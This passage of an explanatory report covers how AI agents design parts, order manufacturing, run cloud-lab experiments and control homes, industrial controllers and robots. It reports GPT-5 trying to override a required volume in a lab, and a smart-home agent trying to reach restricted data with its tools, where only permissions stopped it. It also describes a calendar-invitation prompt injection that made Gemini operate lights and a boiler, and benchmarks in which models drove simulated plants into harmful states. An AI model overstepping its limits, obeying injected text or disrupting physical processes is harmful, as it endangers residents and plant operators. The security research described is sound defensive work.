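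The scores are low partly because a photograph doesn't show the back of a part. With computer-generated images, the six largest models averaged 0.54. But the test was lenient about size. It scaled every part to match the correct one before comparing them, so a bracket of the right shape but half the size lost no points.

*BenchCAD* (2026), a collection of 17,900 programs for parts in 106 industrial families, showed similar weaknesses. Models usually got the outline right but missed screw threads and rounded edges, and they did worst at changing an existing design. In July, McCarthy and Perrett (2026) of Autodesk found that models were improving at such edits but were still far behind human designers. In *CADEngBench* (2026), models had trouble with functional edits and with fitting parts together precisely. Weak editing is a serious handicap for an agent that orders parts, because the agent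 has to edit the design whenever a part doesn't fit.

These results are somewhat dated. On BenchCAD 2.0, a newer version of the test, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.594 and an unreleased OpenAI model scored 0.875, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026).

Circuit boards are harder to judge by looking at the file. *EDA Bench* asked agents to rebuild 35 openly published boards in KiCad, a free board-design program, and then simulated how the copper and components would behave. The best agent built 21 of the 35 boards but scored only 4.58%, because most of what it built failed the electrical tests.

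When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it promoted the model's ability to turn a schematic into a complete board layout. *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026) asks whether this ability is more than a novelty. Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026) argues that OpenAI's video shows the model connecting components but gives no evidence that the finished board works. Quilter sells a competing product, but it is right to distinguish the two, because a board with every connection in place can still fail if fast signals interfere with one another. Astra's score of 69.3% on the EEBench benchmark doesn't show whether its layouts work either, since EEBench simulates circuits and leaves out layout.

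Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reported that Claude had designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and that the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry. A little over a year earlier, the models Anthropic tested couldn't reliably lay out a board. Three devices chosen by the model's developer aren't enough to establish a success rate, and *EDA Bench* covers a wider range of boards. But a working prototype is better evidence than a simulation, and these results suggest that the benchmark's score no longer describes the best models.

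OpenAI ran a similar test, which it announced in *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*. Astra designed the case, circuit board and software of a device for talking to OpenAI's coding agent, and the rules barred people from changing the design directly. According to 凤凰网科技, two employees guided the project and finished the design in less than a week. A contract manufacturer produced a small batch of prototypes in under a month. The device would still need several rounds of review and changes before mass production, because Astra hadn't always allowed for tolerances, assembly details or the manufacturer's limits.

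An agent that can use a specialised program doesn't have to lay out a circuit board itself. Quilter's system, which isn't a language model, laid out a computer with 843 components that started up at the first attempt, according to SlashGear's *This AI Designed An 843-Part Computer*. Human experts spent 38.5 hours on the project, mostly preparing the design and tidying up the result, while doing it all by hand would have taken about 430 hours, according to Quilter's figures reported by Fudzilla.

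All these projects involved hardware companies or engineers. Hobbyists have also described ordering boards that AI designed, often with a mistake or two that they could fix with a soldering iron. Well-documented cases in which an agent also chose the manufacturer, placed the order and paid without human help are much harder to find. Ordering is probably easier than designing the board, since it mostly means uploading files and filling in a form.

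### When the part arrives

The manufacturer ships the part but doesn't install it. Someone still has to screw a bracket to the wall, for example, or connect a sensor board to power and load its software. An agent can hire a person to do this, but that person needs instructions for a part nobody has installed before.

A part that doesn't work causes more trouble. If the sensor board doesn't respond, the design may be wrong, a solder joint may have failed, or the software may have a bug. A human engineer would feel whether a chip is hot and measure the voltage at several points. The agent has to ask someone on site to make these checks and report the results, and it can't easily tell a dead board from a badly placed meter probe.

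According to Altium, which makes board design software, an assembler can solder on a component rotated by 90 or 180 degrees, which usually makes the board unusable. This can happen when the component looks symmetrical and the board has no mark showing its orientation. The assembler's staff typically notice the missing mark if they review the board before soldering.

Other faults are in the design but break none of the manufacturer's rules. For example, an agent might number the pins of a two-column connector down one column and then the other, when the real connector numbers them in a zigzag. Every track is wide enough and far enough from its neighbours, so the order passes the automatic check. The factory then makes the board as designed, with nearly every signal going to the wrong pin. In *Home Hardware, Part 2* (jessfraz, 2026), a developer who designed home electronics with OpenAI's Codex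 found the agent useful for reading data sheets and comparing parts, but had to notice in person that the connectors faced the wrong way.

Experienced people make such mistakes too. The founders of Diode, a circuit board company, used to design hardware at companies like Apple. They say on their Y Combinator page that boards never worked on the first try and had to be repaired under a microscope at best, or replaced at worst.

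Each new board takes time as well as money. If production, delivery and testing take ten days, an agent can try three versions in a month. In those ten days, a programmer could run a ten-second test 86,400 times. Suppose each version independently has a 50% chance of working. The agent will then need two versions on average, or 20 days, and one project in eight will still have no working board after three versions (0.5³).

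An agent can shorten the wait by paying for express delivery, or by ordering several variants at once, which is affordable when bare boards cost a few dollars. But if the agent misread a chip's data sheet, all the variants may have the same fault. Simulation can catch some errors before manufacturing, but not wrong measurements of the wall.

Better models should need fewer versions of a part, but they can't speed up delivery. In OpenAI's project, the prototypes probably took longer to make than to design.

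### Checks on the design and on the customer

Most of a manufacturer's checks concern the design. The automatic check and the engineers' review are meant to prevent waste, and they apply equally to files from agents and from people. If they find a problem, the manufacturer e-mails the customer. An agent can answer that e-mail as long as it understands why the manufacturer wants the change, such as a larger radius in a corner.

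Manufacturers also refuse to make some items, regardless of who orders them. Many won't make weapon parts, or will make them only for licensed customers. Software can flag certain files, but manufacturers rely heavily on staff to recognise such items and ask what they are for, which staff have no reason to do for an ordinary bracket.

Manufacturers run fewer checks on the customer, and these are mostly similar to an online shop's. For larger orders on credit, they also check that the customer's company exists and pays its bills.

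Government export controls cover military goods, some civilian goods with military uses, and often the drawings for both. Under US rules, sending a controlled drawing to a factory abroad can count as an export, even if the finished part comes back. Manufacturers therefore ask customers to declare whether a design is controlled. Controlled work goes only to approved workshops. The controls also concern the customer, so the manufacturer may ask who will use the part and for what.

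The declaration for the temperature sensor is simple, and an agent could fill it in correctly. For a part in an aircraft or satellite, the answer can depend on technical thresholds that companies pay specialists to interpret. As with customs paperwork, the principal is responsible if the agent gets it wrong.

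## Cloud laboratories and automated experiments

An agent that needs a measurement, such as how well a new battery electrolyte conducts, can get it from a cloud laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) defines a cloud laboratory as an automated laboratory that people run remotely through software, while robots carry out the experiments and return the data.

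Customers either send in samples or choose from materials the laboratory stocks, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). The second option suits an agent better, because nobody has to prepare and ship a sample. Cloud laboratories are poorly suited to experiments that need custom-built equipment or constant improvisation by an expert.

### From code to data

*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how experiments can be sent to laboratory robots as code. A scientist or an agent writes a file that specifies what to mix and what to measure, but not how each machine should move. A program checks the file against the current state of the laboratory, for example whether an instrument can do what the file requires. It then turns the file into a chart showing which tasks must wait for others.

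A scheduler assigns the tasks to instruments. During the run, the software checks conditions again before each step and translates the step into commands for the device. The device's readings update the laboratory's records and go back to whoever ordered the experiment. Yang and colleagues used this system to run a conductivity experiment in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan.

A cloud laboratory is harder to share than a cloud computer. A server can restart a failed program from the beginning, but a laboratory can't recover a chemical it has used up or a sample it has contaminated. Instruments also drift out of calibration, so the same instructions can give slightly different results a month later.

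People still prepare solutions, load the robots with plates and pipette tips, and deal with breakdowns. At the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, a jammed rack or spilled sample can stop the work overnight. A graduate student then gets an alert and can log in from bed to look through the cameras, as Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports.

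### GPT-5 and 36,000 recipes

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds automated laboratories, ran the largest published test of a language model in a cloud laboratory and announced the results in February 2026. GPT-5 had to find a cheaper way to make a protein using cellular machinery extracted from bacteria instead of living cells. The protein glows green, so its brightness shows how much of it a recipe has produced.

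In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design plates with 384 small wells, which tested 78 recipes four times each alongside controls. Software rejected designs that used unavailable ingredients or impossible volumes. Because some designs failed this check, the researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed.

Ginkgo's software turned the accepted designs into instructions for the robots, which mixed the ingredients, moved the plates between instruments and measured the brightness. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote a notebook entry and designed the next round. When the laboratory was busy, some reactions ran for up to ten hours longer than planned.

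In six months the project tested about 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates. The best recipe produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published recipe ($698), and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

People contributed much to this result. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' workflows and prepared and loaded the ingredients. In the first round, repeated tests of the same recipe gave very different results, so the staff changed the stock solutions. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. Before the fourth round, the team improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the recipe it was trying to beat. Costs and yields then improved sharply, but the team had changed too many things at once to show how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5.

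The 40% figure comes from tests that people carried out by hand in small tubes. In the robots' plates, the same recipe produced only about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. The figure for the older recipe comes from the original paper on it, not from a side-by-side test.

Smith and colleagues' numbers also imply that about five-sixths of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. The workflow added the same amounts of both to every reaction, so GPT-5's choices probably affected the yield more than the cost of the ingredients. The project shows that a model can plan useful experiments for months, but it doesn't show that the model alone made the protein 40% cheaper.

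After GPT-5 received the new ingredients, it tried to fit in as many as possible and set the amount of water to a negative number to make room, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Ginkgo's technicians noticed the error and ran the experiments anyway, with a slightly larger total volume. Smith and colleagues report that GPT-5 tried to override a required volume, which is probably the same incident, and say they added a rule to prevent it from happening again.

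In another case, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error that left every well on the plate with only two sugars. Smith and colleagues found such fundamental flaws in only two of 480 plates (less than 1%). That count excludes designs the software already rejected and any mistakes that lowered the yield without making anyone suspicious.

OpenAI acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one production system. When the team tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, the recipe produced clearly visible amounts of six.

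### How reliably agents instruct laboratory robots

Ginkgo's staff had written the workflows in advance, so GPT-5 only had to fill in the recipes. Other projects let the agent write the procedure. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023) describes an early one, Coscientist, from Carnegie Mellon University. Its developers gave a language model the manual for a liquid handler, a robot that moves measured amounts of liquid between containers. When they asked the model to colour every other line of a plate, for example, its instructions were mostly correct.

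AutoLabs, from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), writes instructions for a larger robot called Big Kahuna. Scientists and engineers can spend weeks working out such instructions together. According to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), AutoLabs translated all five test experiments into steps for the robot.

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 versions of the system and reports a score of up to 0.89 on difficult experiments. The score combines the share of the agent's steps that belonged in the procedure with the share of necessary steps that it included, so a perfect procedure scores 1. Some errors were harmless, such as adding water in several portions instead of one, but others would have spoiled the experiment. The 2025 preprint reports that versions built on a model without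 step-by-step reasoning treated a 1% solution as the pure substance, while versions with a reasoning model got this right. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

In *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), the robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments. Results improved when an expert worked with the system, but the expert still overlooked some errors, including a missing stirring command and a delay that ruined the timing of an experiment. When non-experts answered the agent's questions, the results were worse than when the agent used its own judgement.

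*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) reports a higher success rate for an agent in the team's laboratory software, EOS. The agent wrote a correct procedure for mixing colours on the first try in 63 of 65 trials (97%). In one of the two failures, it left out the step of fetching a beaker before mixing. The trials took place in a virtual laboratory, where physical accidents such as spills don't occur. The agent needs a user's approval for any action that changes something.

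Connecting an agent to real instruments takes a lot of work. *LAP* (2026) reports that the A-Lab has 28 devices of 16 types and that programmers had to write the connection for each one by hand. In 2026 Anthropic released an early version of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which is meant to cut this work from weeks or months to hours or minutes. MHS reduces each device's functions to simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature. The agent reads a file that lists what the device can measure and adjust, and which safety limits apply. It can then send commands through MCP or write a program that runs several devices together.

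The quantum computer company QuEra used MHS to let an agent work on its lasers, which have to hold an extremely precise frequency. The agent wrote a control program that restores the frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often an agent can write a working program. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Anthropic's model Claude was used to measure protein in samples, some of which foamed and caused errors. Researchers had to steer it towards recognising that these were physical problems, not software bugs. Anthropic describes these trials as early results from selected partners and gives no overall success rate.

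### Invited agents and paying strangers

In all these projects, people had set up the laboratory or simulation for the agent and were ready to help. An agent that uses a laboratory as an ordinary customer gets a standard service instead.

Ginkgo opened its laboratory to outside customers on 2 March 2026, with prices starting at $39 a run. Barchart's *Ginkgo Bioworks Launches Ginkgo Cloud Lab Powered by Autonomous Lab Infrastructure* reports that the service offers more than 70 instruments. Customers can describe an experiment in ordinary language, and an AI system immediately assesses whether the laboratory can do it and what it would cost.

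Ginkgo Cloud Lab also publishes ordering instructions for AI agents. An agent can request the list of services through an API, submit an order and receive a link to a payment page. For $25, the laboratory uses fluorescent bacteria to reproduce a customer's picture of at most 48 by 32 pixels. The order includes time-lapse photos and takes up to a week, according to Ginkgo Cloud Lab's *Full API Reference for AI Agents*.

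An agent ordering as an ordinary customer would find it hard to repeat the OpenAI project. At $39 each, 36,000 samples would cost about $1.4 million. The standard tests take up to about ten days, so six rounds could take about two months even if the agent designed each one instantly. If its results were noisy, the agent also couldn't expect the staff to change their stock solutions. But many questions need only one or two tests, and for those an agent with a modest budget no longer needs a partnership with a laboratory.

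In mid-2026, the service was still receiving only a handful of new inquiries a day, according to Scientific American. The US National Science Foundation has started a $100 million programme to build a network of similar laboratories, and Ginkgo is building a 97-robot laboratory at PNNL that should open by 2030.

### When the robots work but the experiment fails

A laboratory's customer gets numbers, and a failed experiment can produce numbers that look normal. The customer may therefore miss the failure, whereas someone who buys shoes online can see that they are the wrong size. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases silent failures and divides them by cause.

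Sometimes the instructions are wrong but the robot can still carry them out. For example, a procedure may use the same pipette tip for a sample and then for the blank, which is supposed to contain none of the sample. The robot reports no error, but the blank is contaminated and the comparison is worthless. Setty and colleagues collected 11 supposedly correct procedures from a robot manufacturer's tutorials and library, and two of them contained a mistake of this kind. A language model given a list of 22 rules found nearly all the mistakes in a set of 24 procedures, though the test covered only mistakes that broke one of those rules.

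In other cases the instructions are right but something goes wrong physically, such as a missing tip or an air bubble. Expensive liquid handlers have pressure sensors that can detect this, but the cheaper model that many university laboratories use does not. Setty and colleagues added a camera and software that flags unusual images. In a live test, the software detected a missing tip in all five trials. When the robot dispensed too little liquid, it detected the error in six of ten trials with coloured dye but none of five with water, which is as clear as many laboratory liquids. A more expensive setting, which used a vision model to check every well, caught all ten dye failures but only one of the five with water.

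Samples can also get mixed up. If two tubes have each other's labels, the instruments will measure both accurately but attach the results to the wrong samples. Repeating the measurement four times, as the OpenAI project did, averages out random errors, but a wrong label or stock solution affects all four measurements in the same way.

Even a correct measurement can be misinterpreted, and the A-Lab is the best-known example. Its robots mix powders, bake them and scan the product with X-rays. Software then infers what the robots have made by comparing the resulting pattern with those expected from various crystal structures. In 2023 the laboratory's researchers reported in *Nature* that it had produced 41 of 58 target compounds, most of them supposedly new, in 17 days.

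Outside researchers questioned whether the compounds were new and whether the data supported the claims, and *Nature* later published a correction. In 2024 a group that included the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave argued that many of the compounds were probably known materials with disordered structures. In a disordered crystal, two metals share the same positions at random instead of each occupying its own. Ordered and disordered crystals can produce such similar X-ray patterns that software mistakes one for the other.

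*LAP* gives the A-Lab's result as 36 of 57 compounds, presumably because of the correction. Setty and colleagues still use the original numbers, and cite the 17 targets that the laboratory failed to make as evidence that a robot can run without the experiment working. The disputed successes illustrate this better, because the laboratory had already identified the 17 as failures.

OpenAI and Ginkgo avoided much of this difficulty by choosing a protein that glows. An agent studying something harder to measure could pay a second laboratory to repeat the measurement, which would reveal errors such as a missing pipette tip or a swapped label. But if the agent interpreted both sets of data using the same wrong assumption, the second set would only make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

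*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) proposes that agents help plan and coordinate experiments and instruments supply evidence that software can check, while scientists set the goals and verify the results. Verification could easily become the bottleneck, since the A-Lab has become about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American.

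### Who may order an experiment

Besides the identity checks that any business might use, laboratories and their suppliers can check sensitive orders in two ways. In customer vetting, they establish who is ordering and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for this kind of work, such as a job at a research institute. In order review, they examine what the customer wants the laboratory to make or test.

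Neither check depends on whether a person or a program filled in the form. If an agent orders for a university group, the group can confirm the order and explain its purpose, but an agent without an identifiable principal has nobody to do this. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (2023) also requires customers to be legally able to enter into contracts, so the agent's principal has to be the customer there.

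The most developed rules apply to companies that make DNA to order. These companies have screened orders since 2009, and the US government has recommended since 2010 that they also check whether customers are legitimate, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). One supplier, Thermo Fisher, states in its conditions of sale that it routinely screens all orders and may refuse them or involve the authorities.

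In 2024 the US government issued a framework that made such screening a condition for federally funded purchases. A summary by the Center for Health Security (2025) lists suppliers' duties, including further requirements due in October 2026. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. The government also applies such rules through its contracts. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Clause H.49* (2024) treats the Energy Department's contractors and subcontractors as customers under the framework.

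There is debate over whether these rules are enough for cloud laboratories. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for automated research, argues that they are not, mainly because current biosecurity policy wasn't designed for capable AI models combined with laboratories that anyone can reach remotely. Automation makes experiments easier for honest non-experts and for people who would misuse them, and the customer and the robots may be in different countries. The roadmap cites proposals for "know your customer" checks and for a consortium in which cloud laboratories would agree on security rules, as DNA suppliers have done.

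One reason to be cautious about new rules is that a cloud laboratory already has more control over its customers' work than an equipment seller does, because it decides which services to offer and carries them out with its own staff and machines. Strict vetting would also be hardest on students, small companies and researchers at little-known institutions, who have the most to gain from renting equipment they can't afford to buy.

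These objections support matching the checks to the risk more than they support omitting them. A laboratory has no reason to investigate a customer who orders a picture made of bacteria, but it can ask customers for their institution and purpose before accepting sensitive work. A consortium could probably agree on such a standard sooner than a legislature could, though only a law could bind every laboratory.

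## Connected devices and industrial controllers

An agent with permission can command equipment that its principal already owns, such as a heating system or a door lock. Some owners have connected industrial equipment to the internet without protecting it, so strangers may be able to reach it.

### How a command moves something

Heating a meeting room takes a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor measures the temperature, the controller compares it with the target, and the actuator, a motor on a valve, lets more or less hot water into the radiator. The sensor then measures again, and the cycle repeats. An agent can raise the target from 18 to 21 °C by sending a single number, and the system then heats the room without further input from the agent.

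Waterworks and factories use the same principle. Their controllers are often programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that repeatedly read sensors, run a stored program and send commands to pumps, valves or heaters. Engineers call such equipment operational technology (OT). In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners define OT to include building management, fire control and door access systems as well.

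A command to a home device typically goes through the manufacturer's server, which checks that the account may control the device and forwards it. In a factory, access depends more on the network. Many older controllers accept commands without a password from any computer that can reach them, so unauthorized users have to be kept off the network.

An accepted command may have no physical effect. A heating app can show a target of 21 °C while the boiler is switched off, and the agent will notice only if it checks the room temperature later.

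### Homes and buildings

Agents handle simple household commands well. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. To pass a control task, the agent had to achieve the requested state without disturbing other devices. The table gives success rates (%) for three leading models in one of the benchmark's two set-ups.

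| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single command | 94.0 | 93.3 | 94.0 |
| Several devices or conditions | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.0 |
| Vague request | 92.0 | 91.3 | 84.7 |
| Automation | 64.0 | 68.7 | 49.3 |
| Conversation over several turns | 88.5 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| Remembered preference | 86.0 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Question about the home | 88.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| All tasks | 85.2 | 84.1 | 79.6 |

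At a 94% success rate, an office that gave ten simple commands a day would see about three mistakes in a working week. Most would be easy to spot, such as the wrong lamp coming on.

Automations are rules the home follows later, such as switching on the staircase lights when someone moves in the hall. No model got more than 71% of them right in either set-up. A faulty automation is also more troublesome than a faulty command, because the mistake recurs each time the rule applies, possibly when nobody is in the building.

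*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) reports similar abilities in an agent connected to a working smart-home system. The agent switched lights on and off and wrote working automations. In a separate test of tasks with several devices, the best model, Grok 4.1, had an F1 score of 89.9%. Like AutoLabs' score for laboratory procedures, F1 gives partial credit, so an agent that dims only three of four lamps still scores well. Gemma 2, an older and much smaller model, reached only 37.7%, which matters to people who want to run a model at home for privacy.

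The researchers also asked their agent for information from restricted parts of the system. The agent tried to get it with the tools it had instead of refusing, but the permissions blocked access.

Some requests are hard because the agent has to work out what they refer to. *OmniSmartHome* (2026) gives agents pictures and sounds from a simulated home and separately scores whether they chose the right device and whether they achieved the goal. *SimuHome* (2025) also tests whether agents can recognise requests that the home can't fulfil and explain why. Simulated homes leave out flat batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections, so success rates in real homes may be lower, although developers have released stronger models since these tests.

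The best-known example of direct control in larger buildings is from 2018, when Google let a system of neural networks run the cooling in several of its data centres. The system, which did not include a language model, chose new settings every five minutes, and local controllers checked each one against the operators' safety limits before applying it. Operators could take over at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

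Through the owner's account, an agent can also typically lock a connected car, warm its cabin or start charging it. Many connected ovens and washing machines, however, can be started remotely only after someone at the machine has enabled remote start.

Connected devices can also make the other routes easier. If the Stockholm café's agent had controlled a connected lock, it could have let in the driver of its early Sunday delivery, though someone would still have had to trust the agent with the lock.

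### Instructions the principal never gave

An agent with legitimate access can still follow instructions from someone other than its user. In 2025 the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair used instructions in a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant turn off the lights, open the shutters and turn on the boiler in an apartment, none of which the resident had requested.

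Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text an AI agent will read, such as an invitation or web page. The agent's language model receives this text and the user's request as one stream of words, so it can mistake the attacker's text for an instruction from the user. If the agent then sends a command to a device, the device's server accepts it because the account and password are genuine.

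The three researchers staged the demonstration in an apartment they had chosen, and they told Google in advance. Google then strengthened its defences, partly by having the assistant ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. Confirmation works better for unlocking a front door than for switching on a lamp, because people who have to approve every routine action soon stop reading the requests.

### Industrial equipment on the open internet

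Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, counted nearly 70,000 operational technology (OT) devices that anyone could reach over the internet, with concentrations in North America and Europe. They blame configuration mistakes and equipment designed for function rather than security.

The number of devices that scans find varies greatly with what researchers look for. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026), a study of greenhouses and indoor farms, cites scans that found more than 18,700 devices, 60% of them in the United States, using BACnet, a common language for building controls. The same scans found over 102,000 servers that pass messages between connected devices without requiring a login, but only 179 devices in critical infrastructure that used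 Modbus, an old industrial protocol. These totals don't measure danger directly, because a device that answers a scan may control a pump, report the temperature of a greenhouse, or be a decoy that researchers set up to study attackers.

Equipment behind a company's firewall isn't necessarily safe either. In *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026), Croatian engineers who install industrial systems said that most systems they work with have little or no technical security. Some plants run everything on one undivided network, even across several sites, so an intruder who gets in at any point could reach all of it. One participant said that larger companies may at least try to protect their systems, while smaller ones almost never do. These are impressions from one country, but the engineers know the equipment first-hand.

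On 7 April 2026, US agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran had been breaking into internet-exposed controllers at water utilities, energy facilities and local government sites since at least March, according to CipherWatch's *Iranian-Affiliated Hackers Target US Water, Energy and Government Facilities via Internet-Exposed PLCs* (2026). Fixed Intel reports that the attacks disrupted operations and caused financial losses.

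### Why entry is not control

Someone who gets into a plant's network still has to overcome several obstacles to cause a particular physical effect, and some of them don't involve software. A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, and a thermal fuse melts at a fixed temperature, whatever the controller commands. Interlocks prevent dangerous combinations, such as a machine starting while its guard is open. An interlock made of switches and wires still works if an intruder changes the controller's program, but one that exists only in that program may not.

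Many hazardous plants also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and controllers, which shuts the process down when a measurement passes a limit. In 2017 intruders used the malware Triton to attack the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They were discovered because some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis* cites the case as evidence that intruders can compromise even safety systems if the plant doesn't properly separate the safety network from its other networks.

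Staff can also run equipment by hand. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid left 230,000 people without electricity for up to six hours, and the utilities restored power by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers. Manual operation works only where the manual controls still exist and somebody knows how to use them.

An intruder also needs to know how the particular plant is set up. A number in a controller's memory may set the speed of a pump at one site and do nothing at another. Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, depended on detailed knowledge of how those centrifuges worked. For a long time, the effort of gathering such knowledge kept most attackers from targeting physical processes.

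### Can a model supply the missing knowledge?

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how far models could get in disrupting an industrial process without the controller's program or an explanation of which values in its memory mattered. They connected four commercial controllers to simulated processes, such as a water tank and a heater, on an isolated network. Five models each made 48 attempts to bring a process into a harmful state and keep it there for 30 seconds. The models started with access to the controller's network, a description of the process and some live readings. The table shows how many of the 240 attempts reached each stage.

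| Stage | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed some value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Kept the process abnormal for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept it in the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The 62 attempts that changed a relevant value but missed the final goal support the older view that access to a system isn't enough to control it. In these cases, the controller kept correcting the process, its protective functions intervened, or the agent couldn't manage several linked quantities at once.

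The strongest model, GPT-5.5, however, succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts, and at least once with each of the 16 combinations of controller and process. Once it had changed a relevant value, it reached the harmful state in 38 of 40 cases, while the other four models together did so in 37 of 97. It succeeded in all three attempts with only nine of the combinations, so it was less dependable than these totals suggest. Still, in these small simulated plants, a capable model with access could usually take control of the process, working out the missing details as it went.

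When Zhou and colleagues gave agents more detailed readings of the process than their basic set-up provided, successes rose from 38 to 57 in 90 matched attempts. They conclude that unfamiliar equipment slows agents down but doesn't provide lasting security.

Zhou and colleagues' test left out the operators and independent safety systems that help protect a real plant. The researchers also set some of the harmful goals at levels that did not trigger the controller's own protection. In the single-tank test, for example, a level above 85% counted as harmful, but the forced recovery started at 90%. The successes are therefore evidence of gaps in ordinary control programs, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent could burst a tank with a working relief valve.

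Other evaluations also show rapid progress. Cooling Tower, a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. No model had completed it when the institute tested GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular judged that offensive use of OpenAI's newer model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it assessed hacking in general.

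Attackers outside the laboratory also use this kind of help. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that hackers were using AI-generated programs against controllers in American factories, waterworks and energy facilities. The agencies said AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools. They believed the hackers were exploring their targets and preparing for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

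These cases don't show an agent attacking a plant on its own initiative, because people chose the targets and used AI to write software. But they do weaken the argument that plants are safe because few people understand them. An attacker who understands the plant can more easily get past a controller's unchanged factory password, though a spring-loaded valve still works just as well.

### What the agencies recommend

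Official advice to plant owners addresses both intruders and the AI systems that owners install. Against intruders, the NSA and its partners mainly recommend familiar measures: taking controllers off the open internet, installing security updates, restricting who can connect and watching for unusual commands. Zhou and colleagues also recommend checking the commands themselves, so that a controller rejects a change that makes no sense in the current state of the process. They add that permission to see detailed measurements should not automatically include permission to change settings.

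In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies from six other countries published guidance on AI that owners install in their operational technology (OT). Its clearest rule is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies reason that a model can invent plausible false readings, that its decisions are hard to explain afterwards, and that it may react too slowly for a process that changes within a fraction of a second.

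The agencies see more use for language models in the office than in the control room. A plant can send measurements out to a model that suggests when a pump needs maintenance, without giving the model a permanent connection back into the plant. An engineer then decides whether to act. Where AI controls equipment directly, the agencies want people involved in critical decisions, software that keeps the process within safe limits, and a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also want logs to identify the AI separately from human users, so investigators can tell who changed a setting.

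A person in the loop helps only if they have the time and skill to object. The agencies warn that false alarms can distract operators, that staff who rely on AI may forget how to run the plant by hand, and that problems can escalate before anyone notices. They therefore recommend training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate gauge or the sound of a machine.

The guidance is voluntary, and following it takes engineers, test equipment and money. A large power company can probably manage that, but a small waterworks may rely on an outside contractor for its control system. The NSA and its partners warn that such owners may not know their controllers are reachable from the internet.

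## Robots that language models can direct

A smart lock or pump does one job in a fixed place. A robot with legs or hands could in principle do many of the jobs that agents now hire people to do, such as carrying a box from reception to the third floor. How soon that happens depends on how well language models can control robots and on who owns them.

### A planner and a faster controller

Language models are too slow to move a robot's joints one by one. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that a legged robot needs about 83 commands per second to keep its balance, while a language model produces about one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

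Most systems therefore split the work between a language model, which plans and calls functions, and a faster program, which moves the joints. The faster program can be a conventional controller, such as the walking software in a robot dog, or a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a short instruction into movements.

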